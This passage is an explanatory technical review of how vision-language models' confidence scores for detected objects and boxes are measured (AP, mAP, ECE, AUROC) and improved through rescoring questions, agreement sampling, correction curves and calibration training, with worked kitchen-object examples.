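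The average probability of a box's coordinate tokens can be high even when the box is around the wrong object. According to *Propose and Attend* (Shalam, Ben Baruch and colleagues, 2026), this happens because the coordinates become nearly certain once the model has committed to a region. Suppose a user asks for the cup on the left and the model boxes the cup on the right. The first coordinate largely settles which cup is boxed, and the remaining digits follow from that cup's edges. Most of the tokens therefore have a probability close to 1, and so does their average.

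### Average precision

The standard measure of a detector is average precision, or AP. Calculating it for one category, such as cups, takes four steps:

1. Collect the cup boxes from all the test photographs and sort them by score, highest first.
2. Go down the list and mark each box right or wrong. A right box overlaps a real cup closely enough, and no higher-scoring box has already matched that cup. A second box around the same cup is therefore wrong.
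3. After each box, compute the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of real cups found so far).
4. Plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box around a cup is 100 × 100 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the total is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

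Precision can go up and down along the list, so the usual method smooths it. As *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) describes, it replaces the precision at each point with the highest precision at that recall or beyond. With $N$ real objects,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{r\, \ge\, n/N} \text{precision}(r)$$

and any recall level that the detector never reaches contributes zero.

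Suppose the kitchen has two cups and a model draws three cup boxes, of which two are right and one is around a jar. The AP depends on where the false box comes in the ranking:

| Order of the boxes | Precision after each box | Recall after each box | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, false | 1, 1, 0.67 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| right, false, right | 1, 0.5, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.83 |
| false, right, right | 0, 0.5, 0.67 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 |

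In the last row, precision is 0.5 when the model finds the first cup and 0.67 when it finds the second, so smoothing raises the first value to 0.67. Without smoothing, the AP would be 0.58.

In the top row, the scores could be 0.90 and 0.80 for the cups and 0.30 for the jar. Halving them to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 keeps the order the same, so the AP is still 1.00, although the model's confidence in each real cup is now below 50%. A high AP is therefore evidence that correct boxes tend to rank above incorrect ones, but AP does not measure calibration.

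*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) gives an extreme example of this. Its test image has one object, which the detector boxes perfectly with 100% confidence, and a growing number of false boxes around the border at 90%. The AP is perfect however many false boxes there are, but with 100 of them the ECE would be about 0.89. AP also doesn't help a user choose a cutoff. Here, any cutoff at or below 90% would let all the false boxes through.

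Missed objects also lower the AP. In an example from *Beyond mAP* (2022), a detector draws ten boxes for ten real objects, one of them false. The AP is 0.9 if the false box ranks last and 0.81 if it ranks first. It can't reach 1 in either case because the detector missed one object.

Step 1 pools boxes from all the photographs, so scores have to be comparable between pictures. A model that starts every list at 0.98 and lowers the score with each box will do badly on this measure, even if the order within each list is sensible, because its first box in a murky photograph will tie with its first box in a clear one.

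Detectors are usually evaluated by mean average precision, or mAP. On COCO, mAP averages AP over all categories and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The cup box with an IoU of 0.67 would count as right at four of the thresholds and wrong at the other six. A model can lose mAP by drawing loose boxes around objects it named correctly, which wouldn't matter in an object report without boxes.

Improving calibration can lower AP. Soon and Hsieh raised the scores of small objects, which were too low, by replacing each score $s$ with $s^{1/T}$, where $T = 1.28$. A score of 0.18, for example, becomes 0.26. The ECE for small objects fell from 0.102 to 0.047, and more of them appeared among the ten highest-scoring boxes. But when small and large objects were ranked together, AP fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because some false small boxes had also moved up.

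### Comparing models without scores

AP is calculated from detections ranked by confidence, so models that write boxes without scores are at a disadvantage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models*, where they trained Florence-2, a small open vision-language model, to list the objects in aerial and radar images. Its replies gave a category and four corner points for each object, but no confidence score.

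To measure how much conventional detectors gain from their scores, they kept the detectors' boxes and replaced the scores with a constant or with random numbers. The mAP was much lower, partly because detectors output many false boxes with low scores, which normally rank at the bottom, where they do no harm. In the kitchen example, putting the three boxes in random order gives an average AP of 0.83 instead of 1.00.

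Li and colleagues then made the comparison fairer to the detectors by discarding every box below a cutoff before they replaced the scores. They tried a range of cutoffs and kept the best result, which they call mAP<sub>nc</sub>, for "no confidence". Over ten sets of random scores and one constant, the results generally varied by less than half a point. They propose that researchers compare vision-language models and detectors by this measure, or by mF1, the F1 score averaged over categories. These are their results for Rotated FCOS, the better of their two detectors, and the larger Florence-2 model:

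| Dataset | Rotated FCOS, mAP<sub>nc</sub> | Florence-2, mAP<sub>nc</sub> | Rotated FCOS, mF1 | Florence-2, mF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| DIOR-R | 50.0 | 54.9 | 63.6 | 67.9 |
| FAIR1M-v1.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 39.4 | 44.0 |
| SRSDD | 34.5 | 10.4 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| RSAR | 59.0 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 66.5 |

Without scores, Florence-2 mostly matched or beat the detector, except on the small radar dataset SRSDD.

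The argument for the proposal is that human annotators mark categories and boxes but not confidence. Li and colleagues therefore regard the score as a "byproduct" of how detectors work. An evaluation that requires scores from a model that wasn't built to produce them partly measures the model's output format.

To compute mAP on COCO for multimodal models, *Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens* (2026) uses the area of each box as its "confidence score". Ranking boxes by area probably beats a random order, because large objects are easier to detect. In Soon and Hsieh's test, the AP was 0.704 for large objects and 0.430 for small ones. But an mAP computed this way doesn't measure the model's confidence, so it isn't evidence that the model's own scores are good.

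The detectors' results without confidence arguably still depend on confidence, since the cutoff that removes their false boxes works only because false boxes tend to have low scores. The cutoff also gives the detectors some advantage, because Li and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results.

Leaving out scores also prevents users from choosing their own trade-off between false alarms and missed objects. A rescue team searching aerial photographs for a missing boat would accept many false alarms, while someone counting parked planes would not. If the scores are useful, both can use the same detector with different cutoffs. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* defends mAP on similar grounds, because the metric covers every cutoff, so comparisons don't depend on which one the researcher picks.

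The best approach is probably to report results both with and without the confidence scores, as *SHOE* (2026) does for the related task of recognizing what people in a picture are doing with objects. One mode ranks predictions by confidence, using token probabilities for vision-language models, and another counts all predictions equally. For an object report, the second figure would measure how good the list is, and the difference between the two would measure how much the scores add.

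### DetPO and the yes-or-no question

*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, March 2026) is the main test of written scores for boxes. It used 20 detection datasets with unusual subjects, including X-rays, aerial photographs and industrial defects, and had ten example images per category. Its method, Detection Prompt Optimization, automatically improves the description of each category. The model describes the object from the examples, tries to find it in the training images, and looks at its worst false box and its worst miss. It then rewrites the description to exclude the false box and include the missed object, and repeats the process. The final description of "soft plastic", for example, mentions crumpled sheets, bags and loose fragments.

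These are the results for Qwen3-VL-30B, with mAP on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Source of the scores | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | every box gets 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Optimized | the model writes them | 19.4 |
| Optimized | similarity according to SigLIP 2 | 16.4 |
| Optimized | probability of "yes" | 21.6 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of written scores, because other parts of the prompt changed at the same time. The original prompt covered all the categories at once and didn't mention scores. The optimized one covered one category at a time, with the improved description, and specified a ranked list of at most 20 boxes without duplicates. Each of these changes could raise the mAP by itself, so the rise from 11.9 to 19.4 doesn't establish Gare and colleagues' claim that written scores are a significant improvement over having none.

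In an appendix, Gare and colleagues report that the mAP fell from 19.4 to 16.0 when they merged the optimized descriptions into one prompt for all categories. Asking about each category separately may therefore account for nearly half of the 7.5-point gain, though the merged prompt also had shorter descriptions. Neither the paper nor its appendices include the test that would isolate the effect of the written scores. That test would mean keeping the boxes behind the 19.4, setting every score to 1.0 and recomputing the mAP, without running the model again.

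The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because the new scores were applied to boxes the model had already drawn. Gare and colleagues cut out each box and compared it with the category name using SigLIP 2, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. The resulting scores did three points worse than the model's own. One possible reason, suggested by Soon and Hsieh's findings, is that similarity scores of this kind also reflect the object's size and the wording of its name.

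The best scores came from a yes-or-no question. For each box, the software draws a red rectangle on the photograph and asks the same model whether the named object is inside it. The score is the probability of "Yes", normalized in the same way as the option letters in a multiple-choice test:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Compared with the written scores, this raised mAP by 0.8 to 2.8 points for the four Qwen models tested. The improvement is modest but in most cases larger than chance variation, since three complete runs with Qwen3-VL-8B differed by only 0.3 points.

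The model has to answer the extra question once per box, so a crowded picture takes much longer. This scoring method also requires token probabilities, which Gemini 3 Pro's API doesn't provide. Gare and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-VL score Gemini's boxes, and with the optimized prompts the mAP rose from 23.8 to 26.3.

In the error analysis, the yes-or-no scores reduced false boxes but substantially increased missed objects. Gare and colleagues suspect that some correct boxes received low scores. The question's wording may be part of the reason, because it required the whole object to be inside the box and nothing else to be in it. A correct box around a cup in front of a kettle would fail that condition. Rescoring doesn't delete boxes, but a program with a fixed cutoff would drop any box that scored below it.

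Gare and colleagues say the yes-or-no question "effectively calibrates" the model's confidence, but they report only mAP, which would be the same if every score were halved. Their results show that the scores rank boxes better, but leave open whether 90% of the boxes scored 0.90 are correct.

### Other evidence about a box

Shalam and colleagues at Amazon instead score each box by how strongly the tokens of the prediction attend to the image region inside it. If the model writes a box around the counter while its attention is on the window, the box gets a low score.

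Re-ranking an open 8-billion-parameter model's boxes by this score raised its AP on COCO from 20.4 to 37.0. Re-ranking doesn't move any boxes, so the gain should come entirely from the scores. This makes the result better evidence than DetPO's first step of how much good scores help. The method needs no training but requires access to the model's internals.

Cui and colleagues focused on boxes around the wrong object, those with an IoU below 0.1 with the right one. These made up 28% to 48% of errors, depending on the model. About 73% of them surrounded another object that annotators had marked, so they would look convincing on the photograph. Asking again often doesn't correct the mistake. For the four Qwen models, 21% to 48% of errors stayed in the same place when the researchers altered the input in seven ways.

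Their method compares two readings of the same model. First, they fit a simple linear formula that predicts the box from the network's internal vector just before the model writes its first coordinate. The formula learns from the model's own boxes, so nobody has to label any images. On a new photograph, the warning signal is the disagreement between the predicted box $r$ and the written box $\hat{b}$:

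$$u = 1 - \text{IoU}(r, \hat{b})$$

The predicted box is crude. In the three models for which Cui and colleagues report it, it was right 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. But a large disagreement is still a useful sign that the model may have switched objects. They added this signal to a score from another probe of the model's internal vectors. If a person then checked the most suspicious fifth of the boxes, this is the share of errors they would catch, averaged over the six models:

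| Score | Boxes on the wrong object | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Other probe alone | 51% | 52% |
| Other probe with the disagreement signal | 61% | 52% |

A reviewer using the average coordinate probability would catch 31% of the boxes on the wrong object, compared with 20% by checking at random. The disagreement signal changed which errors the reviewer would find but barely changed how many, so it is worth having only if a box on the wrong object is a serious mistake. It would be serious for a robot that has to pick up a cup, but less so for a photo archive. Every description in the test referred to an object that was in the picture. An object report can name things that aren't, and the method might work less well for those.

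Only one of these studies tested the stated confidence of recent commercial models, and it looked at clicks instead of boxes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro screenshots and asked them where to click. On one of the four datasets, ScreenSpot-V2, Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966, far better than most results for stated confidence on images. Nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, so they worked more as a flag for bad clicks than as a probability. Gemini hit the target on only 44.7% of these items, compared with 87.0% for GPT-5.4, and some of its misses may have been unusually easy to recognize.

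On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, stated confidence was again the best of the eight methods for Gemini, with an AUROC of 0.856, but a different method came first for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The ranking of methods on open models barely predicted the ranking on commercial ones (average correlation 0.08). Kumar and colleagues therefore advise retesting the methods on the model that will be used. The same caution seems sensible for boxes, where a score that works for Qwen3-VL may not work for Gemini.

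## Ways to obtain better scores

The options for getting better scores than those in an object report depend on a person's access to the model. Someone using a chat window can only send requests and read replies. A developer using an API can send hundreds of requests automatically and, for some models, read token probabilities. Someone with the model's weights, which are free to download for open models, can also read its internal vectors and train it further.

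| Method | Least access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no question for each object | chat window | one request per object |
| Repeating the request and counting how often each object appears | chat window | about ten requests |
| Describing the picture first, then answering | chat window | one extra request |
| Rephrasing each claim and measuring agreement | interface, in practice | dozens of requests |
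| Correction curve fitted to past scores | interface, in practice | checking hundreds of objects by hand |
| Combining stated confidence with token probability | interface that returns token probabilities | labelled examples |
| Training the model to score its own answers | weights | training data and computing time |

### One question per object

The simplest check is to open a new conversation, attach the same photograph and ask "Is there a kettle in this image?" Wang and Lai (2026) tested this in *CLOSE* on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They had each model describe a photograph. For each object it named, they showed it the photograph again, without the description, and asked whether the object was there. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated.

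When the model was asked whether an object was present, the probability of "yes" separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for the token probability of the object's name in a caption. This is probably because the yes/no question is only about presence, while the probability of a name in a caption also depends on which other objects the model could mention at that point.

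In another experiment, the software rejected the 20% of named objects with the lowest probability of "yes" and made the model rewrite the sentence each time. On 500 COCO photographs, this cut LLaVA's hallucinated objects from 431 to 210 and its real ones only from 1,232 to 1,176, so the share of named objects that were in the photographs rose from 74% to 85%. Qwen's figures were about the same, although 127 of the 440 hallucinations originally counted for it were errors by the standard counting script, which, for example, counts the color orange as the fruit.

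The method fails on the other 38% to 56% of hallucinated objects. The model outputs "yes" for these with probabilities that overlap those of real objects, so no cutoff can separate the two groups.

The probability of "yes" also isn't calibrated. Wang and Lai needed a cutoff of 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.9999 for Qwen to refuse 35% of the named objects. A developer should therefore compare each object's probability with those of earlier objects from the same model and check the objects that rank lowest, whatever their absolute probabilities.

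A chat user sees only "yes" or "no", which is a score with two levels, but even that is useful when every score in the list is 0.90 or higher. The question should be phrased positively, because Liu and colleagues found that two models often gave inconsistent answers to negative questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?" If the picture is murky, it is better to ask what the object is and offer "too unclear to tell" as an answer.

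### Counting agreement

Another approach is to make the same request ten times, in ten new conversations, and count how often each object appears. Suppose the kitchen photograph gives these results:

| Object | Lists that include it | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| kettle | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

Unlike a stated confidence, this score doesn't depend on how the model tends to write numbers, but it is only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence intervals for how often the model would include each object over thousands of lists are about 60% to 98% for the cup and about 17% to 69% for the kettle.

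If a model is repeatedly asked for its top five objects, a score of 0.4 for a kettle may only mean that it often listed the sink in fifth place instead. To measure the model's doubt about whether the kettle is there, the user can ask for every visible object or ask a yes/no question about the kettle ten times.

An object can appear in most of the lists without being in the photograph, because a model can repeat the same error. Suppose the model calls a shiny bread bin a toaster in nine lists out of ten. The toaster then gets 0.9, the same score as a real cup that also appears in nine. The ten lists are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same photograph and the same network, and more lists would only make the 0.9 more precise. Repeating the request helps detect mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not those that the picture and the model's training produce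 consistently.

Sampling also requires some randomness in the replies. If the software always takes the most likely word, all ten lists will be nearly identical and almost every object will get a score of 1.0. Developers can usually control the randomness with a setting called temperature. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a study of text answers, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did not accept this setting on the interface used in the study, so the repeated samples had to use the provider's default.

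Changing the temperature without counting agreement does little. *Instinct vs. Reflection* tried temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The ECE of stated confidence fell from about 0.56 to 0.46 on the college-level MMMU-Pro and stayed roughly the same on most of the other benchmarks.

### Describing the picture first

Xuan and colleagues propose a method called Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting, which takes two requests:

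1. Ask the model to describe the image in detail and give a confidence score for the description.
2. In the same conversation, ask the actual question and request a confidence score that takes the first one into account.

They compared it with a single request, with asking for several guesses, and with self-reflection, in which a second request asks how confident the model is in the answer it has just given. These are the ECE results on the picture versions of the IsoBench problems:

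| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.467 | 0.431 |
| Several guesses | 0.462 | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 0.436 | 0.402 |
| Description first | 0.424 | 0.365 |

The gain is modest, and some of it comes from better answers. The larger model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which would account for about half of the drop in ECE if the model was overconfident throughout. An ECE of 0.365 is still very poor. On the game problems, self-reflection did better than describing first for both models.

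The test covered two models from one family on plotted functions, chess positions and similar problems, and it didn't measure AUROC. For an object report, describing the picture first could do harm, because the model would read its own description, including any hallucinated objects, before it wrote the list. Wang and Lai saw a small effect of this kind, with AUROC dropping by 0.006 to 0.027 when their yes/no question included the description.

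### Splitting and rephrasing

TACO (Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation), from Liu and colleagues, combines separate questions with agreement. A helper model, which never sees the picture, does the language work. The method has four steps:

1. The helper splits the answer into the smallest claims it contains and turns each into a yes/no question. "A red kettle on the stove" becomes "Is there a kettle?", "Is the kettle red?" and "Is the kettle on the stove?"
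2. The helper rephrases each question in several ways.
3. The vision-language model answers every version while looking at the picture, and the software takes the majority answer and computes a confidence.
4. The helper rewrites the original answer to fit the majority answers.

Rewording a question is an alternative to sampling the same wording repeatedly. Liu and colleagues argue that repeated sampling of the same yes/no question produces too little variety, while changes in wording strongly affect models' answers.

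If $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_n$ are the answers to the $n$ versions and $\bar a$ is the majority answer, the confidence is

$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = \bar a], \qquad C_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = \bar a]\; \hat p(\hat a_i)$$

$C_{\text{agree}}$ uses only the text of the replies, while $C_{\text{prob}}$ also uses $\hat p(\hat a_i)$, the token probability of each answer. Suppose five versions of the kettle question get four yeses and one no, and the yeses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then $C_{\text{agree}}$ is 0.80 and $C_{\text{prob}}$ is 0.66.

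Both numbers measure confidence in the majority answer, which may be "no". If four of the five replies were "no", $C_{\text{agree}}$ would also be 0.80, but the score to print beside "kettle" would be 0.20.

These results are for the version that uses only agreement. AMBER tests free image descriptions, and coverage is the share of the real objects that the descriptions mention.

| Model | POPE accuracy, adversarial set | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
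|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.6% → 84.7% | 49.5% → 29.1% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 84.8% → 84.7% | 50.9% → 36.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.2% → 86.3% | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

The method helped most with free descriptions, which are closest to an object report, and reduced coverage only slightly. On POPE's yes/no questions, it helped the weakest model most but did not help CogVLM2, whose accuracy on the "random" set fell from 88.5% to 86.1%. For LLaVA, most of the benefit on POPE came from the separate questions when the absent objects were random or popular. Rephrasing mattered more on the adversarial set, where separate questions alone raised accuracy from 79.6% to 81.7% and rephrasing raised it further to 84.9%.

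Liu and colleagues describe TACO as a calibration method, but their main results are accuracies and hallucination rates, not ECE. Their evidence that agreement tracks correctness is a statistical test showing that answers to rephrased questions varied more when the majority answer was wrong. With thousands of questions, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the test doesn't show how well the agreement score identifies individual mistakes. The method also has the toaster problem, because a model that mistakes the bread bin for a toaster will probably do so however the question is worded.

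The number of model calls TACO makes grows quickly. With $m$ claims and $n$ versions of each, it makes $m \times n$ calls to the vision-language model and $m + 2$ to the helper, so five objects with ten versions each take 57 calls. A chat user could do this by hand on a small scale, for example by asking about one doubtful object in five ways.

### Correcting scores with labelled examples

A user who has checked past reports against the photographs can learn what a model's scores are worth. Suppose somebody checks 500 listed objects and finds this:

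| Stated confidence | Objects | Present | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |

The ECE of the stated scores is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.18. The user then reads 0.95 as 0.80, 0.90 as 0.70 and 0.80 as 0.50, which would bring the ECE on these 500 objects to zero. On new objects it won't be exactly zero, because the corrected scores are estimates. The 0.50 is based on only 50 objects, so it could be off by about 0.14 in either direction.

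With more distinct scores, it is better to fit a smooth curve. Platt scaling, a standard choice, has two constants:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. It can pull a score of 0.90 toward 0.50 but never below it, so it can't correct an overconfident model that writes 0.90 and is right 30% of the time, whereas adding a negative $b$ can.

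A curve is valid only for photographs and models like those it came from. Ferdous fitted temperature scaling to clean photographs, and it made the scores worse in low light. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that a provider's update can change both the answers and their calibration, so a developer has to repeat the check whenever the model changes.

A correction curve cannot separate real objects from hallucinated ones if they all have the same score, because it gives equal scores the same corrected value. If every object has a score of 0.90, the refrigerator and the hallucinated toaster get the same corrected score, perhaps 0.74, and the AUROC stays at 0.5.

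In the fog tests, Gemma-4-E2B's stated confidence stayed near 1.00 while its accuracy fell from 96% to 29%. A calibration curve would turn 1.00 into the same corrected score in clear and foggy conditions, so it would be badly wrong in at least one of them. The stated confidence doesn't reflect the fog, so a better score has to use another signal, such as a yes/no question, repeated samples or the token probabilities.

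### Adding token probability

The researchers behind *Instinct vs. Reflection* combine stated confidence and token probability in one formula. It applies to multiple-choice questions and uses five inputs for each answer:

- the token probability $p$ of the chosen option, as log-odds
- the stated confidence $s$ in that option, as log-odds
- how closely the two agree, $\kappa = e^{-(p-s)^2/\tau}$, also as log-odds
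- the gap between the two most probable options
- how concentrated the token probabilities are on a few options

The combined score is

$$\hat q = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $\phi_j$ are the inputs and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The software learns the weights $w_j$ from labelled questions and applies them to others. No weight can be negative, so raising any one input while the other four stay the same can never lower the combined score. A higher stated confidence can still lower it, though, if it moves further above the token probability, because the two then agree less. A last step changes $b$ until the average score equals the model's accuracy. That shift moves all the scores in the same direction and leaves their order as it was.

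| Model and test | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: combined | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 0.355 | 0.477 | 0.106 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
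| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 0.514 | 0.419 | 0.024 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, MMMU-Pro | 0.265 | 0.372 | 0.085 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Calibration improved a great deal, but the ability to pick out mistakes mostly didn't. In the first four rows, the combined score's AUROC roughly equals that of the better original score, which is useful because a developer doesn't always know in advance which score is better. In the last two rows, it is clearly worse than the AUROC of stated confidence alone. Three of the five inputs come only from the token probabilities, which were no better than chance on those tests, and this may have weakened the combined score.

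Much of the gain in ECE probably comes from matching the average score to the accuracy, which works only while new questions are as hard as the labelled ones. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, as its comparison of the two scores showed, so the improvement is more certain than its size.

The formula doesn't directly apply to an object report, which has no options A to D. A developer could ask a separate yes/no question, use the probability of "yes" as the token score, combine it with the stated confidence and fit the weights on checked photographs. DetPO rescored boxes with a yes/no question, but it replaced the stated scores instead of combining the two.

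With access to the model's weights, it is also possible to correct some of the errors that the yes/no question misses. Wang and Lai compute four signals from the model's internal vectors, such as how much a word's vector changes when a gray image replaces the photograph. They treat the objects that look worst on these signals as hallucinated and those that look best as real, and train a simple classifier on them, so no one has to label any pictures. They then rank every object by a mix of 70% yes/no score and 30% classifier score.

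The mix raised the AUROC from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. Rejecting a fifth of LLaVA's objects left 183 hallucinated ones with the mix, compared with 210 with the question alone, and the mix also kept 22 more real objects. Rejecting half left 19 hallucinated objects but removed a third of the real ones. The user chooses the share to reject, and a share that suits a model with many hallucinations will remove mostly real objects from the lists of a model that hallucinates less.

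### Training on blurred objects

Training can change the number that the model writes, so a chat user benefits too once somebody has trained the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, taught models to lower their confidence when an object is hard to see. They built each training example in four steps:

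1. A small language model picks out the object that a question and its answer refer to, such as a steak.
2. A detector draws a box around it, and a second network traces its outline.
3. The software draws a confidence $c$ between 0 and 100 at random and adds noise inside the outline. The lower $c$ is, the more noise it adds.
4. The example asks how certain the model is of the answer, and the correct reply is $c$.

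For a target of $c$, the number of noise steps is $T_c = T_{\max}(1 - c/100)$. If the maximum were 1,000 steps, a target of 70 would put 300 steps of noise on the steak and leave the plate sharp. The question refers to "the model's answer" as if somebody else had given it, because asking the model about its own answer produced inflated scores.

Training then has two stages. The first trains the model to write the target number $c$. The second, preference optimization, raises the probability of $c$ relative to $100 - c$.

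| Model | ECE, POPE random set | ECE, POPE adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 → 0.423 | 0.548 → 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.412 → 0.405 | 0.477 → 0.395 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.070 → 0.064 | 0.185 → 0.129 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.180 → 0.095 | 0.379 → 0.240 |

Every model improved, but both Qwen models remained badly calibrated. On AMBER's questions about object attributes, Qwen-VL's Brier score fell from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

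Tests of the separate parts support the basic idea. Adding noise to the whole picture didn't help, and neither did training on the original pictures without noise. The first stage alone gave a moderate gain, and the second alone gave almost none. Accuracy on the ordinary questions didn't drop.

The method's weak point is that the target number measures how much noise the software added, not how often the model is right at that noise level. A refrigerator under moderate noise is still easy to recognize, so a model that learned to match the targets exactly would be underconfident about it. A hallucinated object in a clear photograph has no outline to blur, so the method trains the model only indirectly on the errors that matter most in an object report. The second stage also has almost no effect when the target is near 50, because the right and wrong numbers are then nearly the same.

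### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from the fact that a wrong answer can have two causes. The model may misread the picture, or it may read it correctly and reason badly. Their method trains the model to write a description, a confidence in the description, its reasoning, a confidence in the reasoning, and then the answer. The software combines the two scores with the harmonic mean:

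$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{\text{vis}}\, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The result stays close to the lower score. With 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, $\Phi$ is 0.45, and the ordinary average is 0.60.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the software rewards the better ones. With weights $\lambda$, the reward is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \;-\; \lambda_{\text{cal}}\bigl(\Phi - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{vis}}\bigl(c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde S\bigr)^2$$

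The middle term rewards accurate scores. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a score of 0.7 and 0.30 for a score of 1.0.

The last term depends on whether the description was right, which nobody had labelled. Xiao and colleagues use a stand-in, $\tilde S$, which is high if the description depends on the picture and the model was sure of its words. They measure the first by how much the model's probabilities change when random patches hide 80% of the image, and the second by how spread out the probabilities are for each word. Checked against Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts on 1,500 descriptions, $\tilde S$ had an AUROC of 0.746, so it is informative but often wrong.

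The models were trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The table gives averages over thirteen benchmarks, and then results for A-OKVQA, whose questions about everyday photographs are most similar to an object report.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | After training | Qwen3-VL-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average | 51.6% | 72.7% | 61.0% | 76.1% |
| ECE, average | 0.421 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.071 |
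| AUROC, average | 0.524 | 0.763 | 0.553 | 0.764 |
| ECE, A-OKVQA | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| AUROC, A-OKVQA | 0.584 | 0.695 | 0.642 | 0.691 |

These are the largest gains of any method here, and Yang and colleagues later measured similar ones. ECE fell partly because the models gave more right answers. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 21 points, which would have closed much of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence had stayed the same. An earlier method, which trains one overall score with a similar penalty, already brought ECE down to 0.167. Splitting the score in two without the stand-in barely improved on that (0.164).

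On everyday photographs, the models were already well calibrated before the training, which mainly improved the ranking. A similar pattern seems likely for a list of ordinary kitchen objects, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test lists.

### Low error, little attention to the answer

The trained scores do respond to the picture. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematics problems and kept the text, the untrained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, and the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

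Yet when Yang and colleagues replaced each model's description, reasoning or answer, the trained model's score changed even less than the untrained model's. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to give a low score when a missing picture makes a problem unanswerable, without checking what it wrote. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty.

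Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard ones, 40 of them correctly. If it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every easy answer and 0.4 to every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.77. That AUROC is about the same as VL-Calibration's average, but the model achieves it without checking any of its answers.

In an object report, the equivalent would be a model that gives refrigerators 0.97 and small objects on crowded counters 0.70. Those scores would help a reviewer decide where to look first, but not distinguish a real cup from a hallucinated one on the same counter, because both would get 0.70.

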